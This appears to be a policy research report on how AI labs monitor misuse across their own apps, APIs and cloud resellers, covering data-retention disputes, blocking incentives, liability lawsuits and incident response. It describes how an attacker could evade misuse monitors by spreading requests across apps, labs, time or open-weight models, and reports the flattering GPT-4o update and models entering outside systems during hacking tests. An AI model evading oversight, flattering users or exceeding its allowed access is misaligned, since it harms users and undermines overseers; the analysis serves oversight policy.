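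An attacker can also spread requests over time. If the lab deletes its logs after 30 days, someone who sends 60 evenly spaced requests over 100 days never has 20 in the log at once. If the lab keeps no logs, the attacker only has to start a new conversation before the twentieth request. Stored text can also help the lab link requests when it has no user identifiers. If requests from four apps all mention the same hospital server, a search of the logs might connect them.

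Which requests a company stores matters, as well as how long it keeps them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sets out different rules for different labs' models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only requests that an automated classifier has flagged. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps everything for up to 30 days. If the classifier flagged only single requests that scored 0.5 or more, it would flag none of the 60 requests, and AWS would have no stored requests to link later. Keeping everything avoids this problem, but it also means storing a great deal of innocent and confidential text.

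### The 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to approved customers. From that day, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs from both to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode customers' existing zero data retention agreements. Customers could keep those terms only by staying with older models.

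The new rule did not change data retention for consumer accounts, including those used for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company already kept inputs and outputs from these accounts for safety purposes. It keeps them for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training on them. The rule therefore gave Anthropic roughly the same record of its most guarded business customers as it already had of consumers.

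Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that blocked copying and downloading, and they could not alter the record of what they had opened. Anthropic would delete conversations after 30 days, except in safety investigations or where the law required otherwise.

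The rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock. To use Fable 5 there, customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting. AWS told them in its launch announcement that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". With all earlier models, prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Many companies had approved Bedrock for that reason.

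Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had given up its role as a neutral party between companies and labs. InfoQ collected other, more practical objections. Companies that handle regulated data would have to add Anthropic to their list of data processors and amend contracts. A healthcare user pointed out that the law required a special agreement with anyone who received patient data, and that they had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German user called the change a "deal breaker". AWS had also introduced the setting at the same time as the models, so security teams had no time to prepare. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 over data retention, according to a headline that appeared with TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

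The companies' statements conflict on where the Bedrock data went. While AWS was telling customers that the data would leave AWS, Anthropic's June policy said that retained Bedrock data "stays in your AWS environment". AWS's later documentation matches Anthropic's policy. The version of AWS's *Data retention* in force on November 23 says that AWS keeps Fable prompts and outputs in its own systems for up to 30 days, that its own staff do any human review, and that it does not share the content with Anthropic. The old setting still exists, but AWS calls it "legacy" and says that turning it on does not cause any sharing. The version for AWS's separate European cloud already said the same on October 23.

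AWS, not Anthropic, now holds the retained text. The documents show that customers had to permit sharing in June, but not that Anthropic received anything. Google likewise keeps the retained text in its version of the service. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product with a similar name, in which Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

The rule began as 30 days' retention "on every platform", but it did not produce a single log for monitoring misuse. Someone who sends 15 requests through Anthropic's API and 15 through Bedrock scores 1.5 with each company, even though both keep everything for 30 days.

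The dispute had little time to develop before June 12, when Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US government export control directive. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the 30-day rule still in force. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warns professionals who handle confidential documents that the rule still applies.

### Monitoring text that the customer keeps

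On August 19, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. In rough outline, the customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated system examines related interactions together for patterns of misuse. If it finds one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal. In another version, OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer holds the keys.

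OpenAI had added the system to its API documentation by late November. The same documentation allows OpenAI to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep and read the text that its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which could warn a dishonest one.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can store the text in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. An automated system analyzes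 a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends its findings to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention for Fable in the meantime. This meant going back to weaker monitoring for these customers. Anthropic still ran its real-time checks on their requests, but it had introduced the 30-day rule because such checks miss some attacks. The exemption covered their internal business applications, and some products built on Claude could offer it to their own business customers. The exemption will last until December 31, 2026, according to the AWS rules published in early November.

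*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec reports that the system is in public beta. When it detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses and that a security team can load into its existing monitoring software. Amazon and Google operate the safeguards for the versions of Claude they host, and Microsoft's version is still to come. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* also applies it to Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9.

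The OpenAI and Anthropic systems differ in who learns about a problem. OpenAI receives at least a category and a severity. Anthropic's announcement describes findings that go directly to the customer, but doesn't explain what Anthropic itself learns. A bank whose credentials were stolen has every reason to investigate an alert, but if the customer is running the attack, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang, but an unknown software company with a few hundred users would be harder to judge.

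Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can link requests from different customers. Both mentioned attacks that extend over several accounts, but those accounts could all belong to one customer. If the system examines each customer's storage separately, the attacker with 15 requests in each of four apps would still go undetected. The lab might be able to combine scores from different customers without revealing the underlying text, but it would then need a way to recognize that four identifiers belong to one person.

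### Visibility by contract and by ownership

The retention dispute shows that a lab can monitor an app's use without owning the app, because a contract can give it access to the text. With one change to its terms, Anthropic required 30 days of logs from businesses that had previously allowed none, including developers of third-party apps.

But Anthropic could not make the strict version last. It announced an alternative 84 days after the rule, and during that time its main bargaining tool was the most capable model it offered to the general public. A lab with a weaker model would have had less bargaining power, because customers could have moved to a competitor that asked for less. OpenAI presented its alternative partly as a promise to keep offering zero data retention. Competition therefore made it harder for labs to obtain visibility by contract. It might also have led to better technology,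 since both labs now say they can look for patterns across many requests without their staff reading customers' text.

In this dispute, whether a customer was a consumer or a business mattered more than whether the app was Anthropic's own or a third party's. Anthropic already had the conversations of people with personal accounts, who agree to standard terms and rarely negotiate. Businesses had negotiated zero data retention for Anthropic's own app, Claude Code, as well as for the API. So a lab that buys a coding app used mostly by large companies might gain less visibility than it expects, because those companies would want the same protection from the new owner.

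A lab that owns the app has a clearer advantage in identifying users. The 30-day rule gave Anthropic more text from third-party apps but not their payment records, device information or sign-up checks. A lab could require some of this by contract, for example by making the user identifier compulsory or having developers verify their users. Developers might agree to send a scrambled identifier, since it is easy to provide and reveals little. They would probably resist handing over a customer list to a company that sells a competing app.

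Vertical integration can reduce what a lab sees, because companies that compete with its apps have an obvious reason to keep their customers' work away from it. Cognition, which owns Windsurf and competes with Claude Code, publicly welcomed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Factory, which also has an AI coding product, described its customers' code and data as some of their most valuable intellectual property. Anthropic says that it never trains on business customers' data without explicit permission. Most of the objections on record, however, came from regulated companies worried about confidentiality and legal duties, and a lab with no apps of its own would have faced those too.

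It is hard to tell how much safety Anthropic gave up by compromising. The company reported "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the summer, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but its announcement doesn't give the number of cases that only the 30-day logs revealed. If that number was high, a lot of misuse may have gone undetected during the months when eligible customers had zero data retention, whereas a low number would mean the original rule imposed a large burden for little benefit.

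### Where labs have found misuse

The two best-known misuse cases that Anthropic published in 2025 both involved its own app, Claude Code. In August, it reported that a criminal had used the app to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. In November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the app in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic's June 2026 policy cites both as the kind of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. OpenAI's 2025 reports also mostly concern its own app, ChatGPT, and describe accounts that it closed.

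The labs found the attacks where they had the most information, which could mean that integration helps them detect misuse or that more attackers use the labs' own apps. We can't tell which from published cases, because labs can publish only what they detect. Suppose that 100 attackers use a lab's own app and another 100 use third-party apps. If the lab detects 60 of the first group and 15 of the second, 80% of its published cases will involve its own app. The share would be the same if the lab were equally good at detecting both, but four times as many attackers used its own app. It is plausible that more attackers use Claude Code, because a tool that can run commands on a computer is convenient for breaking into other computers.

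Anthropic said in September 2026 that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. This would be hard to detect from account and payment details alone, because the account is genuine and the real customer pays the bills. The lab has to notice a change in how the account is used, which requires some record of its normal use.

To separate the two explanations, testers could run the same simulated attack through the lab's own app, several third-party apps and a cloud reseller, and compare how often and how quickly anyone noticed. This experiment would also show whether the lab missed the signals or saw them and did nothing, which is a separate question about its willingness to police its own customers.

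### Limits of a single company's view

Even if a lab monitored its own app perfectly, it would see only what happens on its own model. An attacker can divide the 60 requests among four labs as easily as among four apps, and each lab will again see a score of 1.5. To link the requests, the labs would have to share information about suspicious users. If a lab buys an app that offers several labs' models, as SpaceX bought Cursor, it can at first also see how the app's users use other labs' models. But it may lose some of that information if it steers users towards its own model and those who prefer other models leave.

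Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no lab logs its use. In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a surveillance tool that appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama model. OpenAI could see the debugging but not what the tool did afterwards. In the hospital example, the attacker might send the 45 most incriminating requests to a downloaded model and the other 15 to a lab's model, which would not trigger the lab's alarm. Integration does not prevent this, and stricter monitoring of the labs' models might even encourage attackers to use downloaded ones.

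Sometimes the developer of a third-party app understands a request better than the lab could. A company that tests clients' computer systems for weaknesses should have a signed agreement listing the systems it may attack, and an app it builds for its staff can check each target against that list. If the staff send 60 requests while testing a hospital's systems, the requests look like an attack to the lab, but the company knows that the hospital paid for the test. An employee with a good reason to use the app may also point it at a system that is not on the list. The lab would have trouble noticing, because the employee's ordinary work looks just as suspicious.

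Anthropic heard something similar from customers in regulated industries, who wanted their own staff to investigate alerts. This was partly because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and their teams already had the training and clearance. Local staff may also be quicker to recognize a false alarm. But a local team sees only its own organization. If ten banks receive the same kind of alert in one week, only the lab or the cloud company might notice.

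Central logs also create a privacy risk. A month of prompts from hospitals, law firms and banks would be valuable to a thief, and the text could include information about patients and clients who never used AI. Governments may also want the text. According to InfoQ, Farris warned that letting Anthropic, a US company, retain European customers' data would put it within reach of US legal requests. AWS is also a US company, so keeping the text inside AWS may not solve that problem.

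If each customer stores its own text, a single break-in exposes less of it, but nobody has a complete record in which to find an attack that spans several customers. Deleting text sooner also makes attacks harder to detect, since a patient attacker can wait for the earlier requests to disappear. A lab that owns the app faces the same trade-off between privacy and detection, but it can decide for its consumer users without negotiating with another company.

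## Whether a lab polices its own apps as strictly as its customers'

A lab that detects probable misuse still has to decide whether to stop it. Closing an account loses revenue, and the lab can rarely be certain what the user is doing. So a lab could know more about the users of its own app than about the users of other companies' apps, and still be slower to block them.

### When blocking a user pays

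A lab that cares only about profit blocks a user when

p × H > m

Here p is the probability that the user is misusing the model, H is the harm that the lab itself would bear, and m is the profit margin it would lose by blocking the user. H includes court damages, fines and customers lost to bad publicity, but not uncompensated harm to victims. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Channel | Margin lost | Harm the lab bears | Lab blocks above |
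|---|---|---|---|
| API | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Own app, heavy liability | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Own app, light liability | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The lab earns 2.5 times as much from a user of its own app as from one who comes through the API, because no other company takes a share. To be equally strict with both, it must bear 2.5 times as much liability for its own app, which means bearing 100 when something goes wrong. If it bears 200, it is twice as strict with its own app as with the API, and if it bears 50, it is half as strict. Whether integration makes a lab stricter or more lenient therefore depends on how much liability it bears.

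The margin also includes the value of user loyalty, which can tempt a lab to tolerate model behavior that users enjoy, such as the flattery in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Better information can make up for a weaker incentive. Suppose that 4 of every 100 users are misusing the model. If the lab can't tell API users apart, it gives each a 4% probability of misuse and blocks nobody. In its own app, account and payment details might narrow the suspects to ten users with a probability of 40% each. The lab would block all ten even under light liability, stopping the four misusers along with six honest people. Light liability matters most when the evidence stays ambiguous. For example, a lab that gives a user an 8% probability of misuse would block that user through the API but not in its own app.

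### Two firms that can each refuse

With a third-party app, either the lab or the developer can turn a user away. Suppose they share the margin of 5 and the heavy liability of 200. The lab earns 2 and bears 40, as before, so it blocks above 5%. The developer earns 3 and bears 160, so it blocks above about 1.9%. If both know p, the pair blocks above about 1.9%, while a single owner would block only above 2.5%. Under light liability, the developer bears only 10 and blocks above 30%. The lab still blocks above 5%, so the pair does too, while a single owner would block only above 10%.

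The same is true of any numbers, as long as the merger leaves the total margin and total liability unchanged. The merged firm's threshold is the combined margin divided by the combined liability, which always lies between the two separate firms' thresholds. So one of the separate firms is at least as strict as the merged firm.

The reasoning resembles the double markup problem. At a probability of 2% and heavy liability, the two firms together would earn 5 and expect to lose 4, but the developer alone would earn 3 and expect to lose 3.2, so it refuses. Separate firms therefore turn away some business that would be profitable for them jointly, which may leave outside victims better off.

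In practice, the two firms rarely have the same information or the same powers. Without a user identifier, the lab may have to cut off a customer's whole app to remove one person. If an app with 1,000 users earns the lab 2,000 and each misuser costs it 40, the lab would tolerate up to 50 misusers before cutting the app off. In its own app, it could close those 50 accounts individually. An outsider might conclude that the lab was favoring its business customer, even though it was applying the same rule to both apps and couldn't remove individual users from the customer's.

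### Liability for failing to stop someone else

Courts and legislatures can change how much a lab pays for harm. Most liability falls on whoever does the harm, but courts may be unable to reach a thief who works from abroad under a false name. Gatekeeper liability falls instead on a firm that could have prevented the wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accounting firm that approves a client's fraudulent accounts.

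In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for holding private firms liable as gatekeepers when they fail to stop others' wrongdoing. Ordinary penalties must be failing to deter serious wrongdoing, and the firms must have too little reason of their own to step in. They must be able to stop the wrongdoing reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. And the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

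The reliability requirement is hard to meet in AI, because a blocked user can try another lab or download an open-weight model. The cost requirement favors putting the duty on the app's owner, which already has the user's account and payment details. But if the model itself is the problem, for instance because it readily writes malware, the lab can fix it once for every app.

Making a lab pay for all the harm from misuse could make it too strict. Suppose that misuse does 400 of harm, and that blocking a user costs the lab 5 and the user 15, the value of the service above its price. The combined loss is 20, so blocking is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 5%. But the lab ignores the user's loss. If it had to pay the full 400, it would block above 1.25% and turn away many honest people. It would choose the right threshold if it paid 100, a quarter of the harm. No court could calculate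 that share precisely, but the example shows that a lab that polices its own app more strictly than its customers' apps may be getting the balance wrong.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Raine v. OpenAI is among the best-known US lawsuits over harm from chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires them to show that OpenAI was careless, while strict liability requires them to show only that a defect in the product caused the harm.

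According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it did requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. If that is correct, one explanation is that copyright owners can afford to sue, so OpenAI would have expected to bear much of the harm from copyright violations. The comparison is imperfect, though, because refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, whereas abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress could be dangerous. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about improving how it blocks content and making emergency services easier to reach.

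The case had made little progress by the summer of 2026. On January 30, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate it with similar California cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By a hearing on July 24 there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge was only beginning to plan how the litigation would proceed, and that it could last for years.

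Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. Both estates have sued OpenAI, Adams's in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit. In April 2026, another woman obtained a court order that kept her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account locked until at least May 6, after she said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). If he had used a third-party app, OpenAI might have had no account in his name to lock.

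The number of plaintiffs is growing fast. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought new cases against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. The states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers but filed separately, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another. Even without a verdict, OpenAI has to pay for its defense, and that expense and the publicity both add to H.

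A lab that supplies only the model is in a different legal position from OpenAI in the ChatGPT cases. Under a widely used principle of US product law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective. It may also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration caused the product to be defective. A lab that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of developers has a reasonable defense when one of them builds a dangerous app. But a lab that helps a developer design its safeguards may weaken that defense.

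Garcia v. Character Technologies tested whether a model supplier could be liable for harm linked to another company's app. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI, and named Google as a defendant. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against both the app's maker and Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. This early ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Google also had much closer ties to the app than an ordinary API supplier, since its founders had come from Google and later returned. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish how far a supplier's liability extends.

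For now, a lab probably bears more harm per incident in its own app than through its API. It is much harder to say whether it bears 2.5 times as much, or whatever multiple would offset its larger margin on the app.

### Company-owned and franchised restaurants

Fast-food chains have a similar mix of ownership. They run some restaurants themselves, while independent franchisees run others under the same name. Customers can't easily tell which is which, so a dirty franchised restaurant damages the whole chain. The franchisee loses only its own customers, so it has less reason to pay for cleaning than the chain does.

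Jin and Leslie tested this in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 Los Angeles restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, deducting, for example, five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for cockroaches. Until January 1998, customers almost never saw the results. Then, after a television exposé, the county introduced letter-grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

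Before the cards, franchised restaurants scored about 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones, after adjusting for neighborhood and type of restaurant. Within the largest chains, the gap was 0.7. Burger King had an unusually large gap of 4.89 points, which shrank to 0.1 once customers could see the grades. Across all chains, franchised restaurants improved by 1.1 points more than company-owned ones after the cards were introduced. This makes it less likely that older kitchens or worse locations explain the original gap, because the cards would not have changed either.

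The restaurants that changed hands before the cards provide weaker support. When the chain took over 34 franchised restaurants, their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as expected. But when franchisees took over 20 company-owned ones, the average rose more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners tend to make improvements at first. The ownership gap is also small compared with other differences. Chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent ones before the cards, and the average for all restaurants rose from about 77 to 90 afterwards, partly because the scoring changed.

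If AI apps work the same way, a lab should be stricter with its own app because a scandal there would hurt the rest of its business. But the restaurant effect depends on a shared name, and Cursor's users know they are using Cursor. Its developer would lose its own customers if criminals took over the app. The comparison fits better when a small developer advertises that its app runs on a famous lab's model, because the developer then gains from the lab's reputation and has less of its own to lose.

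Restaurant customers have a reason to leave because poor hygiene harms them. If a thief uses an AI app to steal a hospital's records, however, the hospital may not be a customer of the lab. Bad publicity might still reach the lab's customers, but many of them would have no personal reason to switch.

### Nuclear plants after their sale

US electricity companies provide evidence on the opposite change, from common to separate ownership. Utilities traditionally owned both power plants and the networks that delivered electricity, and regulators set their prices. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

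*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, which removes nationwide trends that would affect both groups. The reactors under new owners had fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. Workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The new owners also ran the plants more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates deregulation and the accompanying consolidation of the industry with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly from shorter shutdowns.

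The likely explanation is that a safety problem became more expensive for the plant's owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at, say, 30 dollars per megawatt-hour loses 720,000 dollars of revenue for each day it is closed. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown. The sale therefore increased H in the blocking rule.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that output did. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, replicated the analysis of emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as problems with its data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence better supports the claim that the sales did not make safety worse than the claim that they improved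 it. None of these measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophic accident.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. The reactors changed owners and left price regulation at about the same time, and a few large companies came to own many of them, which may have spread good practice. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) covers reactors in 38 countries and records separation from the utility, private ownership and competitive power markets as distinct changes. Reliability, which is not the same as safety, improved considerably in the United States and Canada but little or not at all elsewhere. Separating the plant from the utility evidently doesn't produce the benefit by itself.

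In both the restaurant and nuclear studies, the owner that stood to lose more from a problem appears to have been more careful, even though common ownership went with better hygiene in restaurants and separate ownership went with equal or better safety at nuclear plants. A restaurant chain bears the damage to its whole brand, while a franchisee bears only part of it. An independent nuclear company loses revenue that a regulated utility could partly recover through its prices.

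The nuclear evidence applies poorly to AI misuse. A reactor that has to close stops earning money, but an AI app that helps a criminal keeps running and may earn revenue from that criminal. Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. A lab would face a similar incentive only if serious misuse were likely to get its app taken off the market. The comparison is closer for failures that make an app unusable, because customers will complain and leave even without a regulator.

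### Comparing how labs enforce their rules

The lawsuits and published misuse cases don't establish whether labs enforce their rules differently between their own apps and third-party apps. The Raine family, in its allegation, compares two kinds of request within ChatGPT. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from violators covers the whole company. A breakdown by channel would help, but a high figure for one channel could mean either that the lab was lenient there or that it was good at finding violations.

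Written rules are a poor guide to whether a lab polices its own apps as strictly as its customers', because the lab can enforce the same rule at different thresholds. Who is responsible for enforcement can also differ. If an API customer has zero data retention, OpenAI may not act only because it expects the developer to.

A fairer comparison would be between users whom the lab considers equally suspicious. Suppose its systems estimate a 6% to 9% chance of misuse for each of 1,000 users of its own app and 1,000 users of third-party apps built on its API. If the lab suspends 700 of the third-party users but only 200 of its own, it is probably protecting its own revenue. If it suspends more of its own users, that could mean it fears lawsuits over its own app, or that it can't suspend individual users of third-party apps. Researchers could test which explanation is right by looking only at third-party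 apps that send a user identifier and whose developers suspend anyone the lab asks them to.

The lab would still supply the probabilities, and it could make its own app look well policed by giving that app's users lower scores. Outside reviewers would need to score a sample of the same conversations without knowing which channel each came from.

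## Who can stop, fix and report a failure

Closing an account stops someone who is misusing a model, but it doesn't fix a fault in the model. Suppose a lab updates the model behind several coding apps, and the new version sometimes deletes files without asking. Somebody has to notice, find the cause, limit the damage, restore an earlier version, tell users, inform the authorities if the law requires it, and learn how to prevent a repeat. A lab that owns the app can do all of this itself, but with a third-party app, two or more companies have to cooperate.

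### The steps in each channel

| Step | Lab's own app | Third-party app, through the API | Cloud resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Lab sees complaints, ratings and logs | Developer hears complaints; lab may have logs | Developer hears complaints; cloud company may have logs |
| Find the cause | Lab can examine the model and the app together | Lab examines the model, developer the app | Cloud company's systems are a third suspect |
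| Contain | Lab changes the app or stops the model | Developer changes the app; lab can filter requests or cut the app off | Cloud company can also stop the model |
| Restore | Lab moves everyone back | Developer picks from versions the lab still offers | Developer picks from versions the cloud company still offers |
| Tell users | Lab | Developer, once it knows | Developer, once it knows |
| Report | Lab | Lab, if it finds out | Lab, if it finds out |
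| Learn | Lab has the records and can retrain | Lab can retrain but has only some of the records | Lab can retrain but may have few records |

Separate companies probably lose the most time finding the cause. The app's developer hears the complaints first, but it may suspect its own code. The lab can check whether other apps have the same problem, which would point to the model, but it can't read the app's code. If the developer has zero data retention, the lab has no stored examples either and must ask the developer for some. Each company also has a reason to hope the other is at fault, because whoever caused the deletions may have to pay for them.

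Warning users is also harder, because the lab has the developer's email address but not theirs. Users whose files have disappeared need to know even after the lab has fixed the model.

### Version pinning

Many developers keep using one dated version of a model, which is called version pinning. They have tested their app with that version, and even an improvement to the model could break something. If a developer has pinned the version that deletes files, the lab's fix in its own app doesn't protect that developer's users. The developer may not have heard about the fault, or may need weeks to test a replacement.

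The lab can withdraw the faulty version, but every app that depends on it would then stop working or switch to a version its developer hasn't tested. The lab can also leave the faulty version running and screen its answers with a separate filter. A filter might catch a command that deletes files, but it would struggle to catch a subtler fault, such as a change in the model's personality.

Pinning also protects users from bad updates. Suppose a lab's own app has a million users, third-party apps together have another million, and a faulty version harms one in 100,000 of its users each day. The lab replaces the faulty version in its own app after five days, when it has harmed 50 people. Third-party developers who adopted it take 35 days to replace it. It harms 35 third-party users if 10% of them are on it, and 70 if 20% are. Despite the slower fix, fewer people are harmed in third-party apps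 than in the lab's app as long as fewer than one in seven third-party users received the update.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o model. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when it shouldn't. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and supported rash decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users reported that it even went along with delusions (VentureBeat, 2025).

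Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good. The results of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the update with those of other users, were also good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they commented mostly on tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users in the A/B test liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

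The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that an app sends to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, and paying users were due to follow that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the full rollback after about five.

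OpenAI's ownership of ChatGPT contributed to the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A lab without its own app could still have obtained ratings from developers, who also profit from pleasing their users, but each developer would have had to decide whether to adopt the update. OpenAI alone made that decision for ChatGPT, which, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality.

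Ownership also made the repair quicker. The complaints reached the company that could change the model, and OpenAI could edit ChatGPT's system prompt itself. It couldn't have done that in a third-party app, where the developer writes the prompt. However, developers using a dated version of GPT-4o didn't need a repair, because OpenAI had updated a custom model that it maintained for ChatGPT.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail. The software developer Willison (2025) criticized OpenAI's first explanation as thin, but compared the longer one on May 2 to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

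### Airlines in bad weather

One rollback can't show that common ownership generally speeds up repairs, but there is statistical evidence from airlines. Large US airlines use regional carriers to fly some of their shorter routes. They own some of these carriers and contract with others. In *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* (2010), Forbes and Lederman examined delays and cancellations on the large airlines' own flights. On the same day at the same airport, airlines that owned the regional carrier they used there did better than those that used an independent one. Their advantage was larger in bad weather and when the airport was congested.

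When a storm reduces the number of planes that can take off, an airline must quickly decide which flights to delay. It may want to hold back a small regional plane so that a large one with many connecting passengers can leave. An independent regional carrier has its own costs and schedule to protect, and no contract can cover every combination of weather, crews and aircraft. If the airline owns the carrier, it can order the delay. *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry* (Forbes and Lederman, 2009) found that airlines were more likely to use carriers they owned on routes with more bad weather, as one would expect if they valued this control.

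Contracts between labs and app developers probably leave similar gaps. They can't cover every way a model might fail or specify in advance how quickly each developer should switch versions. But airlines lose money when flights are late, and passengers notice immediately, whereas OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because users seemed to like it. The ability to act quickly helps only if the owner recognizes a problem and wants to fix it.

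### Who noticed the 2026 test intrusions

In 2026, several labs disclosed that models had entered outside organizations' computer systems during hacking tests. A lab running such a test works without a separate app developer and normally keeps full logs. These incidents therefore indicate how well a lab notices failures when it has nearly complete control.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When it became public |
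|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Three Claude intrusions | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in July | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September |

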